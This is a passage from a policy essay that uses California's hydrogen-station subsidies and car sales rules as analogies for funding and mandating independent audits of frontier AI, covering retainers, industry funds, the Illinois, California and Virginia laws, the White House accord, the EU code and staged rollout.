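The terms for new stations became less generous in July 2025. CARB now counts 62.5 percent of a new public station's capacity and pays for ten years instead of fifteen (CARB, 2025). When its staff proposed stronger support for hydrogen that September, the Center for Biological Diversity (2025), an environmental group, objected that battery cars had already beaten hydrogen cars in the market. Californians had bought 168,751 battery cars and 130 hydrogen cars so far that year. The group wants the support to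 go to chargers instead, and its objection to hydrogen would apply however the state paid. CARB also pays for unused capacity at fast chargers, but counts only 20 percent of a new public charger's capacity.

For audits, the closest equivalent is a retainer, a fixed yearly fee for staying ready to work. In the earlier example, two teams shared six clients, and each team lost $2.5 million a year. A yearly retainer of $2.5 million per team would let both break even, so a second opinion for the whole industry would cost $5 million a year.

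A retainer could borrow some conditions from the hydrogen rules. A team that completes no audits in a year should probably get nothing, and the payment should fall if the team's experts are busy with other work. The payment should also depend on which risks the team can examine. A fund that paid by headcount would tend to get more specialists in server security, who are easier to find, and leave the gaps in coverage unfilled. An audit team's capacity would be much harder to measure than a station's, because CARB can calculate what a set of tanks and pumps can deliver, and nobody has a comparable formula for auditors.

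*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The plan is modeled on the German inspection body TÜV, which began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. Each AI company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies. Even the smallest of those contributions would pay for the $10 million audit team in the example.

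An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and auditors would have to rotate between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding. Developers would carry the risk of low demand because they would pay whether or not anyone audited them. Having already paid, they would have less reason to avoid an audit. A company couldn't punish a critical auditor by withholding the next fee, although it could still be slow to hand over documents.

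The fund would share a weakness with the hydrogen credits. Its income would follow capital spending, so it would need a reserve to keep paying auditors if AI investment slumped. A voluntary fund would also give each company a reason to stay out, save millions of dollars and still benefit if audits increased public trust in the industry. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of auditing. They also consider funds run by regulators and payments from insurers or business customers, but find too little evidence to recommend any of these and call for research instead.

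### Paying for capacity that works

California's $9.4 million in reliability grants came to about $209,000 for each of the 45 stations. To get the money, the two operators had to commit to keeping the stations working 95 percent of the time. They planned to spend it on new hardware, spare parts, extra staff, better payment terminals and an app that shows drivers which stations are open.

The grants rewarded reliability but didn't replace lost sales, so the owners still carried the risk of low demand. Average availability rose from around 60 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership puts it at 90 to 95 percent by the end of that year. The partnership's Ben Xiong credits better equipment and more people on site to fix problems. Considering how little the grants cost, this improvement is probably the best result California got from any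 of its payments to stations, though the grants may not explain all of it, since operators also did work of their own. The grants couldn't protect the stations from the supply accident in February 2026.

Capacity credits already gave owners a reason to keep stations working, but that reason weakened as credit prices fell. If the 800 kg station in the example raised its availability from 75 to 95 percent, it would earn another 2.4 credits a day. At $200 each, those credits would bring in $480 a day, which could pay for a technician, but at $48 each they would bring in $115.

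Paying for reliability requires a fair definition of "working". CARB counts a station as available when it can fill a car's tank to at least 95 percent. In their study of breakdowns, Dwedari and Acharya counted a station as down if nobody bought fuel there for 24 hours. A working station that had no customers for a day would therefore be available by CARB's definition but down by theirs. Basing payments on their definition would penalize owners for low demand, which the state was trying to help them survive.

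A funder of audits would need to define a working audit, and one requirement is that its findings still apply. AI companies change their systems so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit of a model the company has since replaced is of little use, like a hydrogen station that has closed. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to expire when those conditions change. A funder could pay part of the fee upfront and the rest for keeping the findings current, which would reward repeat audits over single reports.

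The audit should also be correct, which is much harder to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. If funders did this for a random fifth of audits, without telling auditors in advance which ones, the total workload would rise by about 20 percent, which is a lot for a field already short of people. The check would catch carelessness and favoritism, but it would miss a flaw in a test that both auditors use.

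To run these checks, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The nonprofit would inspect audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their credentials. The government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries to compete for experts.

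No auditor's pay should depend on what the audit finds. Auditors would have a reason to be lenient if they earned a bonus for a clean result, and to exaggerate if they earned one for each problem they found.

### Doing both jobs, or having the government do one

A company that makes both a product and its complement doesn't have to wait for another company to build either one. Tesla opened its first fast chargers in 2012, the year it began selling the Model S, and for years they served only Tesla drivers. Tesla took the risk that the chargers would sit idle, but even an idle charger could help sell cars by reassuring buyers that they wouldn't be stranded. That gave the company good reason to cover the main highways and keep the chargers working. The network grew as Tesla sold more cars, and the company later opened many of the chargers to other makes.

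Tesla's approach would have been much harder with hydrogen. Most Tesla owners could charge at home, so a modest number of highway sites made long trips practical. A hydrogen carmaker would have needed stations near its customers' homes as well. Toyota partly followed Tesla's approach by taking a stake in the owner of True Zero, but only after the market had shrunk.

The AI equivalent of one company doing both jobs is a developer auditing itself. Developers have the experts, the money and complete access to their own systems, and Thurnherr and colleagues accept that they can often create tests more cheaply than anyone else. But people want audits so that they don't have to rely on the developer's word. A developer can still build testing tools and run tests that an outsider later checks, but it can't supply the independent judgment, so Tesla's solution is mostly unavailable to AI companies.

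A government can employ the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. They estimated that the whole field had only a few hundred full-time people worldwide. Taxpayers carry the risk of low demand, since staff are paid however many models they test. The institute therefore doesn't have to please a client, but it also has less pressure to work quickly or cheaply. It tests models before release and has published Inspect, a free tool for building and running evaluations.

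Thurnherr and colleagues think public institutes are the right choice for tests that need secret information and deep access to a model, such as whether it could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. For tests of whether a model helps novices by explaining public information, they prefer paying several outside groups to develop them. Governments can also hire outside experts to work with their own staff, which brings in rare skills and keeps secrets inside the government, but takes more coordination.

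The main worry about relying on public institutes is that they do little to develop other suppliers. If a government then cuts an institute's budget, the country may have no other supplier. Hiring by the institutes could make this worse, because they compete with private auditors for the same few experts. A government that wants more auditors overall would have to train people as well as hire them.

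### Tools and rules that every auditor can use

Before a new hydrogen station opens in California, someone has to check that it fills cars quickly and safely. Several carmakers used to do this with their own test vehicles, and the scheduling, adjusting and retesting could take months. State agencies and their partners then developed a single device that tests a station in one to two weeks. In 2023 CARB offered $1.05 million for an improved version, less than 1 percent of what the state has allocated to building stations.

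Shared tools like this are a fairly safe investment when demand is uncertain. The state doesn't have to guess which developer will succeed, and it loses little if few customers come. But the tool can become a bottleneck. Dwedari and Acharya warned in 2025 that California had only one, so stations that finished at the same time might have to wait for it.

Accreditation could do something similar for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. An organisation could earn accreditation by employing credentialed staff and having a system for checking quality.

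But accreditation can also shrink the supply of auditors. If the first exam is hard and few people can teach for it, the field loses workers it already has. Brundage and colleagues would let people without credentials do limited work on audits, such as technical analysis, and would raise the standard over time. That seems sensible while there are so few auditors, provided a qualified person takes responsibility for the result. Thurnherr and colleagues add that public bodies should explain clearly how to become accredited, so newcomers can judge whether it is worth the effort.

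Safe harbors would lower the legal risk of auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors and researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they follow published testing rules, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse what they learn. In a dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had followed the rules.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes could go further and temporarily take on the liability of outside evaluators. This would probably attract more firms, including small ones that can't afford insurance. But it would also move the cost of a bad audit to taxpayers and give the auditor less reason to be careful. It would therefore need quality checks that the field doesn't yet have. A safe harbor with conditions is cheaper and leaves the auditor more accountable for mistakes.

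Secure access for auditors needs research more than rules. OpenMined's sealed testing environment works with small models, but it would have to become far more efficient to handle the largest ones. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way for a company to prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. A company might use one to prove that it is running the model the auditor examined. These proofs currently need too much computing power for large-scale use.

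Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to pay for a wide research program on audit methods. The program would develop ways to verify how a company used its computing power, which could reveal a hidden model, and ways to detect changes to a model after an audit. They also want independent teams to try to cheat these methods before anyone relies on them.

Most of this research would be useful even if the market for audits stayed small, because METR and the public institutes could use it immediately. The research may take years, but the leading companies don't have to wait for it. Brundage and colleagues want them to start testing deeper audits with simpler methods, such as giving carefully vetted auditors inside the company the same access as its employees.

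## Creating demand in advance: vehicle rules and audit laws

Grants, credits and retainers help suppliers survive until customers arrive. A government can instead create customers through a mandate, a legal duty to buy, build or undergo something. A mandate usually costs the state less than a subsidy. It can also change behavior during the lead time, the period between its announcement and the date it takes effect, because suppliers who expect it to last have a reason to start hiring and building.

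### What a future duty is worth today

Suppose an audit firm has to spend $10 million on hiring and training before a new audit law brings in its first client, and then expects to make $4 million a year for five years. The firm ends up $10 million ahead if the law lasts, but loses its $10 million if legislators repeal the law before it takes effect. It should go ahead only if it thinks the law is more likely than not to survive.

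Legislators could also repeal the law later. If there is a 20 percent chance of repeal before each of the five years, the firm's expected income falls from $20 million to 4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵), or about $10.8 million, and its expected profit falls from $10 million to $0.8 million. If the chance of repeal is 25 percent a year, the firm expects to lose $0.8 million. Investing can therefore be unprofitable on average even if the law will probably survive any given year.

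An audit firm might prefer to wait until the law seems less likely to be repealed or postponed. But if every firm waits, there will be too few auditors when the law is due to take effect, and legislators may then postpone it, partly because of the firms' own doubts. Repeal would also hurt a large consulting company less than a specialist firm, so an uncertain mandate tends to attract generalists first.

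### California's sales rules for cars

In 1990, California adopted a rule requiring large carmakers to make zero-emission cars 2 percent of their sales in 1998 and 10 percent in 2003. In 1996, regulators dropped the targets for the years before 2003, and they later rewrote the 2003 target.

For a while, the rules favored hydrogen. Under an option added in 2003, carmakers could comply partly by producing about 250 fuel cell cars between them by 2008 and 25,000 from 2012 to 2014. In 2008 regulators cut the 25,000 target by 70 percent. The rules also used credits, which carmakers could earn by selling clean cars or buy from each other. In the mid-2010s a long-range fuel cell car such as the Mirai could earn nine credits, compared with three for a Nissan Leaf. Hydrogen still never caught on, and most carmakers complied with battery cars.

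The most ambitious version, adopted in 2022, would have required 35 percent of new cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026, rising to 100 percent in 2035. Battery cars, hydrogen cars and a limited number of plug-in hybrids all counted, so a carmaker could meet the target without selling any hydrogen cars.

The station builder in the earlier example needed to be more than 60 percent sure that hydrogen cars would arrive. Suppose it thinks the sales rule has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that, if it survives, there is a 10 percent chance that carmakers will choose hydrogen on any real scale. The builder should then be only 8 percent sure. Making the rule impossible to repeal would raise that to 10 percent. The rule may even have hurt hydrogen by pushing carmakers to spend their development money on batteries.

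The federal government could also block the rule. California needs federal permission to set its own car standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency granted it for the 2022 rule in December 2024. In May 2025, Congress passed a resolution revoking that permission, and President Trump signed it in June. California and other states sued. In September, California regulators fell back on an older rule that required far fewer electric cars. A companion resolution revoked the permission for California's truck sales rule, which might have brought hydrogen stations some of the larger customers their operators now hope for.

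Battery cars made up 16.3 percent of California sales in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of the cancelled 35 percent target. The gap is only a rough measure of the resolution's effect, because plug-in hybrids would have counted toward part of the target and federal tax credits for buyers ended in September 2025. But a company that had built a factory or a charging network around the 2022 schedule lost the guarantee it provided just before the first target was due to take effect.

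A law requiring AI audits could fail to create the demand that specialist auditors expect, for the same two reasons. A higher level of government could override it, or developers could comply by buying a cheaper kind of audit.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire auditors. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, according to MLex (2026).

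The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It requires audits only for "large" frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates. A startup with a very powerful model but little revenue would be exempt. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

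The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Emotional dependence on chatbots, one of the harms that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover, falls outside this definition.

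Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, so a specialist firm could depend heavily on a single developer and still qualify as independent.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes or making copies. The Act doesn't explicitly give auditors the right to run their own tests on a model, so they may have to argue that such tests are necessary.

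The auditor's signed report must cover the developer's compliance, any material deviations, its internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe and justify what it removed. State officials also receive a redacted copy, which may lack the most informative evidence. Readers of METR's work at Anthropic had a more severe version of this problem.

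The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its definitions don't cover the phrase. In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the results, but frontier AI has no comparable rules. According to a blog post by anintent, the technology trade group NetChoice testified that the bill created "an impossible compliance burden" because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits.

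"Impossible" seems too strong, since an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own procedures even without a safety standard. NetChoice has a stronger case when an auditor must judge whether the developer's tests were any good. Two competent auditors could apply different standards, reach opposite conclusions and both satisfy the Act. The lack of standards makes audits harder to compare and gives developers a reason to look for the auditor with the most convenient approach.

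The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, and only the state attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. A moderately deep audit (AAL-2) costs at least about as much, so a developer that cared only about money would save little or nothing by buying one to avoid the first fine. The threat of being publicly caught breaking the law probably matters more than the fine.

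### How developers and auditors may respond before 2028

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start looking for auditors now, before the audit duty takes effect, because few candidates will qualify at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence. The firm suggests that companies with experience in cybersecurity audits could learn the other skills they need in time.

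Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would let them fix problems before anyone has to publish a report. It would also give auditors paid work in 2027, a year before audits become mandatory. The advice comes from law firms with services to sell, and it doesn't show that developers are following it. But it shows how a future duty can bring spending forward, since a developer that waits until late 2027 might find that its competitors have hired the best auditors.

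An accounting firm could benefit most from the Act. In askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, said people broadly expected that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He said developers might also choose members of the AI Evaluator Forum, such as METR, Transluce and AVERI. The Act requires an auditor to have experience "employing or contracting with" people who understand frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could hire a few specialists as subcontractors and do most of the work with its existing staff.

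That could be a sensible division of labor, since accountants know how to document evidence and manage conflicts of interest. But it also means the mandate could create plenty of work for auditors while adding little demand for the scarcest skills, such as testing whether a model would evade human control. California's sales rules similarly created demand for clean cars but very little for hydrogen.

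The votes in Illinois suggest that the state is unlikely to repeal the law soon, so the main threat is the federal government. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The Act lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if it requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports and the state formally recognizes it. Auditors would keep their customers in that case, but would lose them if Congress overrode state audit laws without putting anything similar in their place.

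### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California has taken almost the opposite approach. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set rules for auditors but don't require any AI company to hire one.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending an auditor over lapses such as misrepresentations or poor cybersecurity, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

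The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire a verification organization to develop or operate AI in California, but it gives companies a small incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but not conclusive. A developer might pay for an audit to strengthen its defense, but it can't know how much weight a jury will give the audit.

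SB 813 could still be valuable as a form of accreditation. If the criteria for designation are demanding, other states could require their developers to use a designated auditor. But designation under lax criteria could make weak auditors look better than they are.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Ordinary research on a public model would probably fall outside this definition, as would an audit unrelated to legal compliance.

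The version of AB 1405 that Newsom signed requires auditors to disclose their standards, keep their evidence for at least ten years, and state what they couldn't examine (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors can't assess systems they helped design. During an audit, they can't negotiate for a job with the client or assign anyone who held a significant role at the client in the audited subject within the past year. These restrictions address a real risk of conflicts of interest, since developers and auditors compete for the same people.

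Licensed accountants still have to register, but if they follow their own profession's standards, they automatically satisfy the law's independence rules and most of its rules on reports. This may make entry easier for accounting firms than for specialist AI evaluators, who have no equivalent professional standards. Registration is also weaker than accreditation. Auditors describe their own methods and qualifications, and the registry must carry a notice that a listing isn't a state endorsement.

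BSA, a software industry group, complains that California is creating an auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure exists, according to MLex. That objection would be stronger if SB 813 forced companies to buy audits. Working groups, published criteria and a registry are a large part of that infrastructure, and someone has to create them first. BSA's narrower point, that California's rules could conflict with national and international standards, is more persuasive, though SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where it can.

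Illinois has created demand for audits but has not specified which auditors are good enough. California's law will provide more guidance on auditors, though it does not guarantee them any customers. Its first deadline falls on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without much of that guidance.

Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. HB 797, approved on April 8, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026), directed a state technology commission to examine whether Virginia should create a framework for verification organizations. The deadline for the report was set at November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). If the commission recommended a framework, it also had to consider licensing the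 organizations. The study could eventually lead to a mandate, but audit firms can't use it to secure a loan.

### The White House accord

The fastest-growing source of demand for AI audits in late 2026 is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

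The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company has agreed that by December 31, 2026, it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

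The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December and letting the work take years. The published commitment also doesn't specify what the auditor should examine or whether the company must hire one again the following year.

Six companies looking for auditors within a few weeks is still a big change in such a small market. In the earlier example, six clients a year were enough to support one specialist team with a healthy profit, assuming they returned every year. If each bought only one audit, a team with yearly costs of $10 million would have no income in its second year. An auditor deciding whether to train new staff should therefore put much more weight on a client's second contract than on its first.

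Because the deadline is so close, the accord will mostly create competition for existing auditors. Anthropic might be able to cite METR, whose staff already work in Anthropic's offices, and hire nobody new. Companies without such a relationship may hire whichever large firm can start soonest.

The accord could become more valuable if the government made it law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. That possibility may encourage some firms to enter the market, but the accord is still much weaker than a legal duty with a deadline and a penalty, because the companies can abandon it and the government may never write the regulation.

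### Federal bills and the European code

In Congress, the leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to disclose more about their risks and undergo third-party audits. MLex reports that the bill would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. It had not advanced by September 10.

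A federal mandate would in some ways be better for auditors than a state one, because it would be harder for another government to override and could set one standard for the whole country. OpenAI's Chris Lehane prefers federal rules for this reason and to protect sensitive information. But a federal law can discourage investment while Congress is still debating it. A firm that prepares for Illinois's requirements may have to start again under different federal ones, or find that Congress has cancelled the state requirements and delayed its own.

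Anthropic has also been circulating a draft, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Without a license requirement, new evaluators could enter the market more quickly, but buyers would have to judge their competence.

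The European Union already expects some outside testing. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. For models that could pose risks on a very large scale, signatories agree to test the model themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it.

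A company can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searches for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

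The second exception is an unusually direct response to the chicken-and-egg problem, because it creates demand without making a company break the rules when there is nobody to hire. But it also weakens that demand, because a developer that would rather not let outsiders in has little reason to help more evaluators enter the market and could discourage applicants by offering low pay or difficult terms. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing each failed search, including the terms offered, which would also provide better evidence of where the shortages are.

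The code requires evaluations of models rather than audits of whole companies, but those evaluations would still give specialists some of the technical work that an Illinois audit might not provide.

### Buyers who can demand audits without a new law

A government can require audits of the AI it buys, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The US government's FedRAMP program does something similar for cloud computing. Companies need a security authorization to sell cloud services to federal agencies, and accredited private assessors do much of the checking. Companies that don't want government business can ignore the program, but the business is valuable enough that many have paid for the assessments.

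Procurement rules can take effect sooner than a general mandate because an agency can often add an audit requirement to its next contract. But officials can remove the requirement just as quickly, or waive it when they urgently need a product. With only a few frontier developers to choose from, an agency may not want to reject the best model over a missing audit. A contract would also normally cover just the model the government buys, while some of the most serious risks come from models that developers use only internally.

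Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents, since they pay for them. In the 1890s, when electricity was new and there were no good standards for safe wiring, fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which grew into the product-testing company UL Solutions. An AI insurer could similarly charge lower premiums to developers that pass an audit, or refuse to cover those that haven't had one.

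An insurance discount for audited developers has to be large enough to pay for the audit. If a developer pays $5 million a year for insurance, and a $1 million audit earns it a 10 percent discount, it loses $500,000 by having the audit. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate the chance of a frontier AI disaster, and they have no financial reason to pay for audits that only reduce damage above their coverage limits. An insurer with a $100 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident causes $100 million or $10 billion in damage. Governments could strengthen the incentive by requiring developers to carry much more insurance, but that would be another mandate.

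Business customers have created audit markets before. No general law requires cloud software sellers to get a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the seller's controls over matters such as security and privacy, but many companies won't buy the software without one. A single report can satisfy hundreds of customers, so the seller has a good reason to pay for it.

Customers might well push AI developers toward similar audits, but they would mainly ask about their own risks. A bank wants to know whether a model leaks its data or goes down during trading hours, but has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customer demand could therefore support a large audit industry that rarely examines catastrophic risks, and people could easily mistake the size of that industry for progress on those risks.

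### Which duties a shallow audit would satisfy

A shallow audit that checks company documents only to confirm that the required paperwork exists could satisfy several of these measures. The table covers the measures that have reasonably clear text or an official list of commitments.

| Measure | Must anyone undergo an audit or outside test? | Would a shallow audit be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, each year from 2028 | For much of it, but not for internal controls |
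| California SB 813 | No | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Probably, if the auditor is competent and states the audit's limits |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Signatories, with exceptions | No, because outsiders must test the model |

Illinois is the hardest case to judge. An auditor could complete part of the work by comparing the developer's website with a list of required documents. But the audit report must also include a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce the framework. That would be hard to do honestly without interviewing people and examining past decisions, and such work is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

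The ban on misleading statements could require even deeper work. If a developer says publicly that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor who takes the ban seriously might want to test the model. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an auditor could decide that it only has to check whether the developer had some reasonable evidence. The attorney general or a court may eventually have to decide how thoroughly auditors should check such statements.

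The depth of an Illinois audit also depends on what the developer promised. Each framework must cover ten topics, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities and protects its models' weights, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety for them. If one developer promises to test every new model for fifteen dangerous abilities and another promises to test for three, the first developer's auditor has more to check and the developer has more ways to fail, so a cautious company lawyer might recommend a shorter list.

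Weakening its promises would do a developer some harm, because it has to publish its framework and justify any material change, so journalists and competitors could see what it had done. A legislature that wanted deeper audits could set minimum tests, give auditors an explicit right to run their own, and let a regulator read the full report. Each of those requirements would direct more of the new demand toward the specialists who are hardest to find, and would make the law harder to comply with if there weren't enough of them when it took effect.

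## Matching stages of capacity to stages of obligation

A legislature that wants deep AI audits can introduce them through staging, which means building a small part that is useful on its own, setting a measurable condition for expansion, and expanding only after meeting it. Under an ordinary phase-in schedule, a duty grows on a set date, whether or not anyone is ready for it.

### What the option to stop is worth

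Suppose a region could build fifty hydrogen stations for $100 million. The network would be worth $200 million to the region if demand were strong and $20 million if it were weak, and its planners estimate a 40 percent chance of strong demand. Building all fifty at once would lose $8 million on average (0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 − 100 = −8), so the region shouldn't do it.

The region could instead spend $20 million on ten stations in one district and watch them for two years. If demand is strong, it builds the other forty for $80 million, but the delay cuts the network's value from $200 million to $180 million. If demand is weak, it stops, with ten stations worth $4 million. The plan's expected net value is 0.4 × (180 − 80) + 0.6 × 4 − 20, or $22.4 million. The gain over building all fifty at once comes entirely from the weak case, where the region saves $80 million and gives up $16 million in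 benefits.

Waiting makes less sense when the region is already confident. The table gives average values in millions of dollars.

| Chance of strong demand | Build all fifty now | Build ten, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | +22.4 |
| 76% | +56.8 | +57.0 |
| 90% | +82 | +70.4 |

At 90 percent, the region would be paying mostly to confirm what it already believed, and staging would be the worse choice if the delay cost more than about $7 million.

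The example also assumes that demand at ten stations predicts demand at fifty. With network effects it may not, because a driver might refuse a car that is practical in only one district but buy it once the whole region has stations. If the trial looked like a failure half the time even when demand for the full network was strong, staging would be worth only $3.2 million at the 40 percent chance. The first stage therefore has to be complete enough for some group of people to use it.

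Audit capacity is cheaper to build than hydrogen stations, and delay may cost much more. Suppose yearly audits would lower each year's chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. Each year without them would then cost $10 million on average, as much as the specialist audit team in the earlier examples. This favors starting early with narrow audits and deepening them in stages, rather than waiting until deep ones are possible.

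### The plan to start hydrogen in a few districts

*An Analysis of Near-Term Hydrogen Vehicle Rollout Scenarios for Southern California* (Nicholas and Ogden, 2010) lays out a first stage of this kind for the Los Angeles area. Carmakers would sell the first cars in a few districts, or clusters, such as Santa Monica and Irvine, and fuel companies would put the first stations there. As ITS-Davis' *Roadmap for the Coming Hydrogen Fuel and Fuel Cell Vehicle Rollout* describes, the two industries would then move on together to the next area.

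In the model, 8 to 24 stations arranged this way put the average driver 2.5 to 4 minutes from the nearest one. With the cars scattered across the whole Los Angeles basin, the average drive to a station would take 11 to 15 minutes. A few extra stations between the clusters would serve drivers on longer trips.

| | 2009–2011 | 2012–2014 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 636 | 3,442 | 25,000 |
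| Clusters | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Stations | 8 | 20 | 42 |
| Cost of new stations | $20 million | $52 million | $98 million |
| Cost of hydrogen per kg | $77 | $37 | $13 |
| Average drive from home to a station | 3.9 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

Each cluster would have at least two stations, so drivers would have a backup if one broke down. Half of the first eight would be portable refuelers, which cost less to install than permanent stations and are easier to move.

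Nicholas and Ogden assumed that drivers would pay $10 per kilogram. At that price, the first stage would lose $67 per kilogram, or about $11 million a year. The third stage would lose $3 per kilogram, or about $19 million a year. But it would serve 39 times as many cars, so the yearly loss per car would drop from about $17,000 to less than $800. They calculated that the network could recover its initial investment of about $200 million by 2024.

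The plan set no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Its car numbers came from carmakers' announcements, an industry survey and California's sales rules, and the model moved to each new stage on schedule. Nicholas and Ogden acknowledged as a weakness that the rules required carmakers to produce clean cars but didn't require energy companies to build stations for them.

Hydrogen cars arrived more slowly than projected. Ogden's 2014 slides, hosted by the International Energy Agency (IEA), used a projection of 34,000 in the Los Angeles area by about 2017, but Greater Los Angeles had 9,065 in 2025. If the plan had required 3,442 cars on the road before the third stage, the state would have held back $98 million for at least a year or two, since Toyota began selling the Mirai in California only in late 2015. After that delay, the state would also have known more about how well battery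 cars were selling.

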